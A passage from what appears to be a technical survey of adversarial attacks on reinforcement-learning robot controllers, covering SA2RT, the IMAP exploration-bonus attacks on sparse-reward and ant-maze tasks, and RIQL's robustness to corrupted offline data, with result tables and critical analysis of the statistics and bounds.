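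Ordinary testing would have missed these weaknesses. On a simpler controller, pushes of up to 100 newtons in four standard patterns caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker with the same force limit caused a fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple this simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, and in their successful attempts the robot stayed up for between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned attacker held to similar limits.

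Retraining the cave controller with a 5% chance of meeting the attacker made it withstand newly trained attackers with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Its speed tracking barely changed. In 2020, naive adversarial training severely degraded the performance of Zhang and colleagues' agents, so keeping the chance of an attack low and starting from a trained controller may both matter.

*Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applied a similar idea to the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Its method, SA2RT, trains an attacker that can alter the robot's observations and actions but is penalized for every step on which it does so. The attacker therefore learns to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. The attacker and controller train in turns, as in ATLA, but the attacker's reward depends on safety failures such as falls.

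The researchers compared SA2RT with domain randomisation, the usual practice of varying noise and physics at random during training. In simulation, controllers trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94% of runs under random disturbances and in none under the learned attack. SA2RT controllers succeeded in 97% and 96% respectively. On the real robot, the researchers measured the share of successful crossings on five kinds of terrain.

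| Terrain | Domain randomisation | SA2RT |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rises from 65% to 90%, a gain of 25 percentage points, or the paper's headline 40% in relative terms. Zhang, Cao and colleagues describe five groups of ten trials per terrain, but 50 pass-or-fail trials can't produce a figure such as 47%, so the description of the trials or the scoring must be incomplete. The gain on slopes and stairs is too large for this to matter much. In a separate test, the robot had to follow a 120-second dance. The controller with domain randomisation lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the SA2RT controller finished the dance and had a 32% lower tracking error.

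## The same running tasks with a reward only at the finish line

The attackers trained on the dense running tasks received a reward at every step. In *IMAP*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the same kinds of robots on tasks that give a reward only at the finish line, and gave the attacker little more than the result of each run to learn from. Their attack, also called IMAP (for "intrinsically motivated adversarial policy"), lowered the sparse Walker2d victim's score from 0.95 to −0.04, while SA-RL lowered it only to 0.85. IMAP works like SA-RL but adds an exploration bonus to the attacker's reward, much as VIME did for robots learning to run. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a revised version of the paper.

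### What the tasks pay

The six tasks are SparseHopper, SparseWalker2d, SparseHalfCheetah, SparseAnt, SparseHumanoid and SparseHumanoidStandup, in which the humanoid has to stand up instead of run. Zheng and colleagues describe a two-part reward for SparseWalker2d. The first part is 1 when the robot's forward position x is at or past the goal x_g, and the second is a small penalty for every step.

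No victim averages more than 1, so the episode probably ends at the finish line. Otherwise the robot would collect another point on every later step. Failed episodes on SparseHalfCheetah score roughly −0.09 each, by a calculation given with the results below, so the step penalties seem to add up to about 0.1 over a full episode. If that holds for all six tasks, a robot that crosses the line halfway through the allowed time scores 0.95, and one that crosses at the last moment scores 0.90.

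On the dense Hopper task, a robot that falls at step 200 loses most of its return. On the sparse task, a robot that falls misses the 1-point reward at the finish line, just as it would if it ran out of time. Falling early even scores slightly better than running out of time, because the robot receives the per-step penalty for fewer steps.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker sees the state s that the victim is about to receive and adds a perturbation δ to it, with ‖δ‖ no larger than the budget ε. The victim acts on s + δ. As with SA-RL, the frozen victim becomes part of the attacker's environment:

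P_attack(s′ | s, δ) = P(s′ | s, π_v(s + δ))

Here π_v is the victim's policy and P is the simulator's ordinary transition rule. The attacker doesn't know the victim's network, its outputs or its value function, and it can't change the physics. These conditions rule out PA-AD and Robust Sarsa, because they compute gradients through the victim's network.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's training reward either, since a robot in use no longer needs it. That reward may include many hand-tuned terms or exploration bonuses. The attacker instead gets the negative of the surrogate reward, which the researchers choose to suit the type of task. On the sparse tasks, the surrogate is close to the task's own reward.

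Not knowing the victim's training reward was not much of a handicap. In the first version of the paper, the researchers ran SA-RL on the dense tasks twice, once with the true reward and once with a simple surrogate. The surrogate produced the stronger attack on 16 of the 22 victims, with the clearest advantage on HalfCheetah. The researchers suggest that the true reward's smaller terms, such as the costs for motor effort and contact forces, interfered with the attacker's training. The full training reward caused a similar problem for Shi and colleagues' attacker on the four-legged robot.

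These conditions still favour the attacker in other ways, because it reads the victim's exact state at every step and can train against the victim for up to five million steps before the test.

### Why random exploration isn't enough

SA-RL explores by adding random noise to its own choices, as is standard in PPO. PPO then makes choices more likely if they led to a better result than expected. If the victim crosses the finish line in every training episode, no choice leads to a better result than the others, so PPO has no basis for making any of them more likely.

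An attacker that explores at random may very rarely find an attack that works, as an invented example shows. Walker2d's observation has 17 numbers. Suppose that toppling the robot takes a push in the right direction on three of them for ten steps in a row. An attacker that picks directions at random gets all 30 right about once in a billion attempts. In five million practice steps, it has less than a 1% chance of causing a fall even once. With a dense reward, it could learn before ever causing a fall, because getting the first few pushes right would already slow the robot a little and give the attacker some reward.

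The step cost makes matters worse on SparseWalker2d because it gives the attacker a small reward for every extra step the victim takes. Zheng and colleagues report that SA-RL learned to prolong the episode, which earns it at most a tenth of a point. If the best attack is to knock the robot over, this reward led SA-RL away from it.

### Four exploration bonuses

IMAP's attacker maximises J_E + τ J_I. J_E is the negative of the surrogate reward, averaged over the states the victim passes through. J_I is the exploration bonus, and τ sets its weight. All four bonuses depend on d(s), the share of time the attacked victim spends in state s, with later steps discounted.

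**State coverage** is the entropy of this distribution:

J_SC = −Σ d(s) ln d(s)

Entropy is highest when the victim spends equal time in every state. A trained runner normally repeats the same stride, so the attacker can raise the entropy only by pushing it into postures it rarely takes. The victim may not have learned to recover from these.

**Policy coverage** uses the same formula but replaces d with ρ, which combines the distributions from all the attacker's training rounds so far:

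J_PC = −Σ ρ(s) ln ρ(s)

State coverage measures novelty only against the latest round, so the attacker can alternate between a few slightly odd gaits and earn the bonus every time it switches. With policy coverage, the bonus for each gait shrinks as the record of it grows, so the attacker has to keep finding states that are new compared with everything it has tried.

**Risk** rewards the attacker for keeping the victim close to its starting state s₀:

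J_R = −Σ d(s) ‖s − s₀‖

The researchers call this a measure of risk, but it is the negative of the average distance from the start and does not account for danger.

**Divergence** concerns the attacker's behaviour rather than the victim's. A second network, the mimic π_m, slowly learns to imitate the attacker's policy π_a. The bonus is high in states where the two still disagree:

J_D = Σ d(s) D_KL(π_a(s), π_m(s))

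D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The mimic lags behind the attacker, so the attacker earns this bonus by continually changing its methods.

### From a distribution to a bonus per step

PPO needs a reward for each step, but the formulas above score a whole distribution. Zheng and colleagues convert them into per-step rewards by taking the derivative of the objective with respect to d(s), which measures how much the objective would rise if the victim spent slightly more time in state s. For state coverage, the reward is −ln d(s) − 1, so rarely visited states get a higher reward. For risk, it is −‖s − s₀‖. This is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which optimizes a complicated objective by repeatedly solving a linear approximation of it.

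The coverage bonuses also need an estimate of d(s), and nobody can count visits to states made of 17 continuous numbers, because the victim never visits exactly the same one twice. The researchers instead measure how far a state is from its κ nearest neighbours among the recorded states s₁, s₂ and so on:

d̂(s) = κ / Σⱼ ‖s − sⱼ‖

The density estimate d̂ is the inverse of a state's average distance to those neighbours. State coverage takes neighbours only from the latest round of practice, while policy coverage takes them from the whole history. A state with an average distance of 1 gets a bonus of ln 1 − 1 = −1, and one with a distance of 0.1 gets ln 0.1 − 1 = −3.3. In 17 dimensions, a true density would fall with the 17th power of the distance, so d̂ is not really a density. It still ranks states in the right order, which is most of what the attacker needs.

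The attacker keeps separate value functions for the surrogate reward and the bonus. At each update, it adds the two estimates of how much better an action was than expected, with the bonus estimate multiplied by τ.

### The bias-reduction multiplier

An attacker that earns a large enough bonus for producing unusual gaits may have little reason to stop the victim from finishing. The researchers address this by lowering τ when the attack itself stops improving, which they call bias reduction. They had earlier used a similar method to train ordinary agents on sparse rewards.

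After each round k, the attacker's score J_E should be at least β times its score in the previous round, where β is 1 or more. A multiplier λ keeps track of whether it is:

λ_k = λ_{k−1} − η (J_E(k) − β J_E(k−1)), with λ never below 0

τ_k = 1 / (1 + λ_{k−1})

Training starts with λ = 0, so τ = 1 and the bonus has its full weight. If the score falls short, λ rises by the shortfall times the step size η, which reduces the bonus's weight. At λ = 4, the bonus has a fifth of its original weight. This rule makes sense when the score is a positive number, such as the share of victims stopped. When the score is minus the victim's reward, as the first version of the paper defines it, a β above 1 makes the demand easier to meet instead of harder.

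The method also assumes that the bonus causes any fall in the score. On a sparse task, the score may be flat because the attacker hasn't found a failure yet, which is when it needs the bonus most.

### Results on the dense tasks

Zheng and colleagues first ran IMAP on the four dense running tasks, where they could compare it with SA-RL on victims with known defences. The 22 victims included ordinary PPO agents and agents trained with ATLA, SA-PPO, a combination of the two, RADIAL or WocaR. Both attacks used the surrogate reward. The table gives the average return over all the victims for each robot, with 300 episodes per victim.

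| Robot | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,346 | 2,915 | 1,306 | 1,345 | 1,149 | 1,510 | 1,452 |
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,035 | 2,850 | 2,853 | 2,513 | 3,265 | 2,826 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,513 | 5,226 | 2,462 | 2,433 | 2,427 | 2,730 | 2,720 |
| Ant | 5,058 | 5,039 | 1,544 | 1,672 | 1,520 | 1,554 | 1,539 |

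The best of the four IMAP attacks beat SA-RL on 15 of the 22 victims, tied on three and did worse on four, but this comparison gives IMAP four attempts to SA-RL's one. Policy coverage alone beat SA-RL on 13 victims and lost on seven. Its average was about 12% lower than SA-RL's on Hopper and Walker2d, and less than 2% lower on HalfCheetah and Ant. Some wins are too small to count. Against the RADIAL agent on HalfCheetah, IMAP won by 13 points, but the standard error of the difference was about 100.

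The headline result concerns WocaR, which the researchers considered the strongest defence at the time.

| Robot | WocaR, no attack | Under SA-RL | Under the best IMAP attack | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 1,850 (−49%) | 1,646 (−54%) | Policy coverage |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,871 (−31%) | 2,740 (−34%) | Risk |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 (−29%) | 3,734 (−38%) | State coverage |

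The abstract of *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* gives these losses as 34% to 54% "across four single-agent tasks", but the results include WocaR agents for only three of them, omitting Ant. SA-RL accounts for most of the damage in each case, so the result is stronger evidence that WocaR agents are vulnerable to learned attackers than that the bonuses are needed to reveal this vulnerability. A different bonus worked best on each robot, which supports the paper's advice to try all four.

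Some of the other defences held up unevenly. The RADIAL agent lost 17% of its score on Walker2d and 65% on HalfCheetah. SA-RL cut the ATLA agent's score on Ant from 4,894 to 0, even though ATLA trains agents against the same kind of attacker.

That zero is odd, because under the standard reward a robot that works its motors without getting anywhere scores below zero, and by a different amount each time. Zheng and colleagues report the score as 0 ± 0, and report the same for the ordinary PPO agent on HalfCheetah under SA-RL and three of the four IMAP attacks. An exact zero in every episode suggests that the experiments either cut returns off at zero or ended these episodes almost immediately. In either case, the scores can't show how far below zero an attacker could have pushed these victims' returns.

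Overall, the bonuses helped only modestly on the dense tasks, as expected when ordinary exploration already finds most of the weaknesses.

### Results on the sparse tasks

The sparse scores are averages over 1,000 episodes. Each cell with two numbers gives the victim's score without bias reduction, then with it.

| Task | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
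| SparseHopper | 0.01 | 0.00 / −0.01 | 0.16 / −0.05 | −0.03 / −0.02 | −0.02 / 0.01 |
| SparseWalker2d | 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.91 | 0.63 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| SparseHalfCheetah | 0.30 | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| SparseAnt | 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.96 | 0.12 / 0.10 |
| SparseHumanoid | 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.24 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
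| SparseHumanoidStandup | 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.36 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.87 |

The most striking result was on SparseWalker2d, where the risk bonus found an attack that stopped the victim within half a million training steps, a tenth of the number SA-RL used. On SparseHumanoidStandup, SA-RL lowered the victim's score to 0.88 after five million steps, while policy coverage lowered it to 0.4 in half as many and to 0.23 by the end.

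Without a bonus, SA-RL still nearly always stopped the hopper and usually stopped the ant. On SparseAnt, the best IMAP result is 0.10 and SA-RL's is 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance. The sparse reward left the attacker without information on only two of the six tasks, where the victim presumably almost never fails under random interference. On SparseWalker2d, random noise had almost no effect.

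The attack with the risk bonus stopped both the sparse Walker2d agent and the sparse hopper every time. Testing only with SA-RL would have made the Walker2d agent look much more robust than the hopper.

### How often the victims actually failed

The step cost blurs these scores a little, because an average of 0.85 could mean that the victim failed more often or that it took longer. The standard deviations help to separate the two. Suppose every successful episode scores about a and every failed one about b. If m is the average score and s the standard deviation, the share of failures is

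(a − m)² / [(a − m)² + s²]

On SparseHalfCheetah, a successful episode scores 0.98. This is the victim's score under the risk bonus, where every episode succeeded and the standard deviation was zero. Under SA-RL the victim scored 0.30 ± 0.51, which implies that it failed in about 64% of episodes. Under policy coverage it scored 0.04 ± 0.35, which implies a failure rate of 88%. The same arithmetic gives a failed episode a score of −0.08 or −0.09 in both cases. On SparseHumanoidStandup, the implied failure rates are about 11% under SA-RL and 70% under policy coverage.

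Under the SA-RL attack, the victim scored 0.85 ± 0.23 on SparseWalker2d, compared with 0.95 without an attack. If a failure scores −0.04, as it did under the risk bonus, this mean and spread fit a victim that failed in about 6% of episodes and scored 0.91 in the rest. If the step costs add up to 0.1, the drop from 0.95 to 0.91 means that the robot finished with only about a tenth of its time left, instead of half. This delay accounts for nearly half of the attack's small effect and agrees with the researchers' remark that SA-RL was dragging the episodes out.

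The attack with the lowest score also isn't always the one that stops the victim most often. On SparseHopper, the researchers mark policy coverage with bias reduction as the best attack, at −0.05 ± 0.22. The risk bonus scored −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.00. Even one finish in 1,000 episodes would have raised that deviation to about 0.03, so the risk bonus stopped the hopper every time. A deviation of 0.22 means the hopper still finished in about 5% of episodes against policy coverage with bias reduction. That attack scored lower because its failed episodes lasted longer and drew larger penalties for the victim.

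### Why the risk bonus works on some robots and not others

The risk bonus was the most effective of the four on the sparse Walker2d and Humanoid tasks but had no effect on HalfCheetah or the standing-up task, where the victim scored 0.98 and 0.99. Zheng and colleagues explain this by the precarious balance of Hopper and Walker2d, which soon fall when an attacker disturbs them near the start. They note that the bonus works best on tasks where a dangerous state ends the episode.

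The formula suggests a more specific reason. The bonus at each step is −‖s − s₀‖, which is never positive and falls as the robot moves away from its starting state. The attacker therefore loses least when the episode ends early. On Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, it can end the episode by making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues' penalty for every step the robot survived gave their attacker much the same incentive.

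A fall doesn't end the episode in HalfCheetah or in the standard version of the standing-up task. If reaching the goal does end it, as the scores suggest, then the attacker can end the episode early only by letting the victim succeed, and the risk bonus would reward it for doing so. That would explain why the attacker with the bonus did much worse on HalfCheetah than SA-RL, which had no bonus and still cut the victim's score to 0.30. A merely useless bonus should have left the attacker about as strong as SA-RL. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it would be easy to test by running SparseHalfCheetah with episodes that continue to the time limit after the robot crosses the finish line.

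The policy coverage bonus doesn't depend on how the episode ends, which may be why it had the best average across the tasks. It was the only bonus that worked well on the standing-up task.

### What bias reduction added

The researchers report that bias reduction improved IMAP on half of the sparse tasks, but the individual results on the six tasks here are less favourable. With bias reduction, the victim's score fell in nine of the table's 24 pairs, stayed the same in three and rose in 12. The best result for a task improved only on SparseHopper and SparseAnt, by 0.02 each, and the SparseHopper improvement came from longer episodes rather than more failures.

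The method did help where a bonus had clearly come to dominate the attacker's behavior. On SparseHalfCheetah, the divergence attack went from 0.33 to 0.12, and on SparseHopper, policy coverage went from 0.16 to −0.05. But on SparseWalker2d it ruined the best attack in the table, which went from −0.04 to 0.80. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the attacker going back to dragging out the episode to collect step costs once the bonus weakened. This is the weakness in the method's main assumption, since here the surrogate reward distracted the attacker from a better strategy that the bonus encouraged.

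Some of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers agents in general rather than attackers. One of its two questions is how to reduce the bias that an exploration bonus introduces.

### Defended victims and the performance bound

The dense results list each victim's training method, but the sparse results list only the task, so they can't show whether SA-PPO, ATLA or WocaR would protect a robot that has to reach a finish line. A defence that keeps 80% of a dense return might keep nearly all of the successes if the robot only slows down, or almost none if it stops before the line.

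Theory doesn't fill the gap. The bound in the previous section limits the loss under attack to a factor of 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)² times the average distance between the attacked and unattacked action distributions. A short calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, shows what this means for a sparse reward. Take γ = 0.99, a single payment of 1 and no step costs. The factor is 20,000. The victim can't lose more than 1, so the bound is only informative if the average distance is below 1/20,000, or 0.00005. If the reward is instead anything from 0 to 1 at every step, the factor is the same but the return can reach 100, and the limit is 0.005. (The 1% limit given earlier allowed for rewards of either sign, which doubles the possible loss.)

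Discounting makes the bound even less informative. A reward received at step 400 is worth only 0.018 at the start, so a victim that normally finishes at that step can lose at most 0.018. For that victim, the bound is informative only if the average distance is below one in a million.

Most of this is an effect of the formula rather than of sparse rewards. The term max|R| treats a payment of 1 as though it could arrive at every step. A better bound for a single payment follows from running the attacked and unattacked policies side by side, with their random choices matched so that they pick the same action as often as possible. In state s, they pick different actions with a probability equal to the distance between their distributions. Until that happens, the two runs are identical. Afterwards, the attacked run can fall behind by at most one payment of 1, discounted to that step. Adding up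 over all the steps gives

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ E[ D_TV(π, π_wc) ] / (1 − γ)

The factor is now 100 instead of 20,000, and the bound is informative when the average distance is below 0.01. With a reward from 0 to 1 at every step, the same argument gives a factor of 10,000 and a possible loss of 100, so the limit is again 0.01. By this measure, a guarantee is no harder to obtain for the sparse task than for the dense one.

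This limit is still demanding. At an average distance of 0.01, the two policies would typically choose different actions about once in the first hundred steps, and the bound has to allow for the case where a single different action keeps the robot from reaching the finish line. A trained robot can usually recover from one odd action, but the attackers in these experiments found sequences of odd actions from which it couldn't.

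## Maze navigation with a reward only at the goal

On the sparse running tasks, the robot only has to keep moving forward, but in the ant mazes, a four-legged robot also has to find its way to a goal. An attacker can therefore keep it from reaching the goal by tipping it over or making it lose its way. Researchers have tested maze agents by falsifying a trained ant's observations, as on the running tasks, and by corrupting the logged data an agent learns from. The difference between dense and sparse rewards is much larger when the logged data is corrupted.

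### The mazes and what they pay for

The U-maze is one corridor bent into a U, with the start at one end and the goal at the other. The four-rooms maze has four connected rooms. The medium and large layouts in D4RL, the collection of logged data described earlier, have longer, branching corridors. The ant observes its position, joint angles and velocities, but gets no map.

The sparse versions give a reward only when the ant reaches the goal. The usual dense versions give a reward at every step based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the walls. Suppose each of the three legs of a U-maze is 8 metres long, and the ant loses a point per step for every metre between it and the goal. The ant starts 8 metres from the goal. It is 11.3 metres away at the first corner and 8 metres away again at the second, after two-thirds of the route. If an attack traps the ant at the start, the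 ant loses 8 points a step, but if an attack traps it at the first corner, it loses 11.3. The second attack looks stronger on the dense return, even though it let the ant cover a third of the route. In the sparse version, both runs count as failures.

### Attacks on a trained ant

Zheng and colleagues tested ant robots in the U-maze (AntUMaze) and the four-rooms maze (Ant4Rooms) against the same attacks they used on the sparse-reward running robots. The scores below are averages over 1,000 episodes. The failure rates are estimated from the averages and standard deviations with the formula in the previous section.

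| Attack | AntUMaze score | Failures | Ant4Rooms score | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0% | 0.91 | 5% |
| SA-RL | 0.32 | 62% | 0.34 | 60% |
| State coverage | 0.30 | 64% | 0.32 | 61% |
| Policy coverage | 0.37 | 58% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Risk | 0.97 | 1% | 0.74 | 21% |
| Divergence | 0.28 | 65% | 0.24 | 69% |
| Best bonus with bias reduction | 0.19 (policy coverage) | 74% | 0.22 (risk) | 70% |

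Random noise of the same size changed neither average. For the Ant4Rooms victim, however, the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.23 without an attack, which implies occasional failures, and 0.00 under random noise. One of these figures may be a misprint.

SA-RL, which has no exploration bonus, stopped the ants in about 60% of episodes. It had barely found an attack on SparseWalker2d, so failures must be much easier to find by chance in the mazes. The divergence bonus scored 0.04 lower than SA-RL in AntUMaze, which could be luck. In Ant4Rooms the gap was 0.10, more than four standard errors. Those standard errors cover variation between episodes but not between attackers trained from different random starts, which can be large.

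The lowest score in each maze came from an attack with bias reduction. Here the paper reports only the best of the four bonuses per maze, so these attacks had more chances to do well than SA-RL did. (The paper's text also gives the AntUMaze result as 0.22, while its results table has 0.19.)

The same formula gives a failure rate of about 81% for SA-RL on SparseAnt, where the ant only has to cross a line. The maze ants failed less often, even though a maze offers more ways to fail. The victims and the distances differ, so this doesn't show that mazes make an ant more robust. The scores also don't show how many ants fell and how many got lost. Recording each ant's final position and posture would show this.

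### Why the risk bonus does little in a maze

The risk bonus stopped the victim every time in sparse Walker2d but barely affected it in AntUMaze. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the right bonus depends on the type of task. They attribute the risk bonus's success on Walker2d to that robot's poor balance, and the four-legged ant is much harder to topple.

The shape of the maze may matter too. The risk bonus penalises distance from the starting state, so it should favour attacks that keep the ant near the start. But in a U-maze, the goal is close to the start in a straight line. In the example above, an ant at the goal is 8 metres from the start, closer than it was at the second corner. The bonus therefore gives the attacker little reason to stop the ant from finishing the last part of the route. As on HalfCheetah, the attacker may even gain by letting the victim finish, if a fall doesn't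 end the episode. That explanation is also untested here.

In Ant4Rooms, bias reduction lowered the risk attack's score from 0.74 to 0.22. Part of this gain came from removing the distraction of the bonus, since SA-RL reached 0.34 with no bonus. The remaining difference, from 0.34 to 0.22, suggests that the bonus was useful early in training.

The divergence bonus rewards the attacker for changing its own behaviour, regardless of where the ant is. The coverage bonuses reward unfamiliar states of the victim, which in a maze include its positions. An ant on its way to the goal passes through many positions, so the attacker can earn some of the coverage bonus without interfering. That may be why policy coverage did slightly worse than SA-RL in both mazes until the researchers added bias reduction. Zheng and colleagues recommend policy coverage as the first attack to try on an unfamiliar agent.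 This is reasonable given its average over all tasks, but without bias reduction it would be a poor choice in a maze.

### Learning from a corrupted log

An attacker or a faulty sensor can corrupt the log before the ant is trained on it. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such corruption on the running robots and then in the ant mazes. They corrupted only the log and evaluated every trained agent in a clean simulator.

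Behaviour cloning (BC), the simplest method tested, copies the logged actions and ignores the rewards. Decision Transformer (DT) also learns by copying, but it predicts each action from the recent history and the return still to come. CQL and EDAC learn a Q-function that is trained to give low values to actions poorly represented in the log.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns Q(s, a), the value of a logged action, and V(s), the value of the state, and then trains a policy to copy each logged action with weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Actions that seem better than usual get more weight, but the policy never trains on an action outside the log. When Yang and colleagues replaced the copying step with a policy that directly maximised Q, performance under corruption fell to nearly zero. They concluded that copying is the main source of IQL's robustness.

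Their own method, RIQL, makes three changes to IQL:

- It rescales the observations, so that inputs with large values don't dominate.
- It replaces the squared error used to fit Q with the Huber loss, which is x²/(2δ) for errors x up to a threshold δ and |x| − δ/2 beyond it. With a squared error, an error of 30 pulls on the estimate 60 times as hard as an error of 0.5. With the Huber loss at δ = 0.5, the two pull equally hard.
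- It trains three or five Q-functions and uses one of their lower quantiles. The estimates tend to disagree more on corrupted entries, so these get lower values and less weight in the copying step.

### Corrupted logs of running robots

Each test on the running robots corrupts one element in 30% of the logged transitions. The researchers add random noise of up to one standard deviation to every number in an observation, action or next state. They replace rewards with random values between −30 and 30, because smaller reward noise tends to have little effect on offline methods.

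The results below are averages over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

| Corrupted element | BC | DT | EDAC | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 21.5 | 51.1 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 20.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 60.9 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Next states | 23.8 | 51.1 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |

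Overall, RIQL's score fell 17% from its clean-data level and IQL's fell 31%. BC's fell only 0.4%, but its clean-data score was already low. EDAC outperformed every other method when actions were corrupted but failed almost completely when observations or next states were, so results for one corrupted element are weak evidence about the others.

False next states did the most damage to IQL. The target for Q(s, a) is r + γV(s′), and a false s′ can make V(s′) very wrong. Yang and colleagues found that this produced a few extreme targets, while false rewards hardly changed the distribution of targets. IQL normally trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate, which made the errors worse here because the estimated values kept falling and became hugely negative. In tests of RIQL's components, the Huber loss helped most against false next states.

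The researchers also corrupted the data deliberately. They trained an EDAC agent on the clean log, then used its Q-function to find the false observations, actions and next states with the lowest values. For rewards, they reversed the sign. RIQL's average score fell from 60.0 under random corruption to 56.2 under these attacks, and IQL's fell from 43.6 to 33.1. Reversed rewards did little harm on their own, leaving IQL with an average of 57.8. If 30% of the rewards have the wrong sign, the average reward for a movement is still 40% of its true value, so a faster stride still has a higher average reward than a slower one.

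Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much IQL can lose. Apart from two terms for imperfect copying, it is

[2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √(Mζ/N)

where R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of transitions, ζ adds up the corruption over all of them, and M measures how well the log covers the states and actions that a good policy needs. The bound shrinks to zero if the corruption grows more slowly than the log. At γ = 0.99, though, it is informative only when Mζ/N is below 0.0001. Replacing 20% of a log's rewards with values between −30 and 30 makes ζ/N about 6, and M is at least 1. The proof also assumes that IQL has already learned the correct values, which is exactly what false rewards can prevent in a maze.

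### The same test in mazes

For the mazes, the researchers reduced the share of corrupted transitions from 30% to 20%. They also cut the noise on observations and next states from 1.0 to 0.3 standard deviations, because the algorithms were more sensitive to this noise in the mazes. The action noise stayed at 1.0, and the reward noise apparently still ranged from −30 to 30.

The tests used four D4RL logs, two for each maze layout. In the "play" logs the ant walks between hand-picked places, and in the "diverse" logs it walks between random ones. BC, DT and EDAC scored 0.0 in all 16 tests. The full results for the other three methods, with standard deviations, are as follows.

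| Log | Corrupted element | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | Observations | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 5.0 | 18.0 ± 4.7 |
| | Actions | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 63.5 ± 5.4 | 64.6 ± 5.2 |
| | Rewards | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 12.4 ± 8.1 | 61.0 ± 5.8 |
| | Next states | 37.5 ± 28.6 | 32.7 ± 8.4 | 63.2 ± 5.4 |
| Medium, diverse | Observations | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 11.9 ± 6.9 | 12.5 ± 7.9 |
| | Actions | 15.0 ± 22.3 | 65.6 ± 4.6 | 62.3 ± 5.5 |
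| | Rewards | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 8.3 ± 4.5 | 22.9 ± 17.9 |
| | Next states | 20.8 ± 14.2 | 35.5 ± 8.5 | 41.8 ± 7.2 |
| Large, play | Observations | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 27.3 ± 5.1 |
| | Actions | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 33.1 ± 6.2 | 33.2 ± 6.3 |
| | Rewards | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 27.7 ± 8.0 |
| | Next states | 4.2 ± 5.5 | 1.6 ± 1.5 | 25.0 ± 6.4 |
| Large, diverse | Observations | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 24.9 ± 10.7 |
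| | Actions | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 33.7 ± 5.9 | 30.9 ± 9.4 |
| | Rewards | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.1 ± 1.1 | 20.2 ± 17.0 |
| | Next states | 4.2 ± 7.2 | 2.5 ± 2.9 | 16.5 ± 5.7 |

The maze results include no scores for clean data, so a score of zero doesn't prove that corruption caused the failure. BC would probably do badly even on clean data, since many of the logged runs go to other destinations and BC copies them all.

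IQL's scores are easier to interpret because it can clearly learn these mazes, averaging 49.0 over the four logs with false actions. With false rewards, it averages only 5.6. False rewards did much less harm on the running robots, where rewards are dense, even though those logs contained a larger share of false rewards. IQL averaged 63.3 there with false actions and 59.1 with false rewards.

RIQL's overall average is 34.5, compared with 19.4 for IQL. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Yang and colleagues chose RIQL's number of Q-functions, quantile and Huber threshold separately for each log and each kind of corruption, but kept IQL's two main settings fixed for all experiments. Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference between 12.4 and 61.0 on the medium play log, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

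### How false rewards hide the goal

The true reward at the goal is only 1, and a random value between −30 and 30 has a larger magnitude 97% of the time. Discounting widens the gap. At the γ = 0.99 used in these experiments, a goal 300 steps away is worth only 0.05 to the ant, while a false reward of 15 on the next step is worth 15, about 300 times as much.

Averaging out false rewards helps less in a maze than in a running task. The false rewards average zero, so they cancel out if the log has enough similar transitions. When 30% of the rewards in a running task are replaced, every movement keeps about 70% of its normal average reward, so a fast stride still earns more on average than a slow one at every step.

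In a maze, only the goal gives a true reward, but noise can corrupt the reward anywhere. With 20% of the rewards replaced, the average at the goal falls from 1 to 0.8. By a rough calculation, the average reward over n similar transitions has a standard error of about 7.7/√n. For the goal to stand out from the noise by two standard errors, the log would need about 375 transitions in every small area that the learner treats as alike.

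Reaching the goal also gives a reward only once and ends the episode. Suppose the false rewards in some stretch of corridor average 0.5. If the log includes a way to stay there, the learner could value that stretch at up to 50, because staying appears to yield 0.5 at every step. It would then estimate a higher return for keeping the ant in the corridor than for walking it to the goal.

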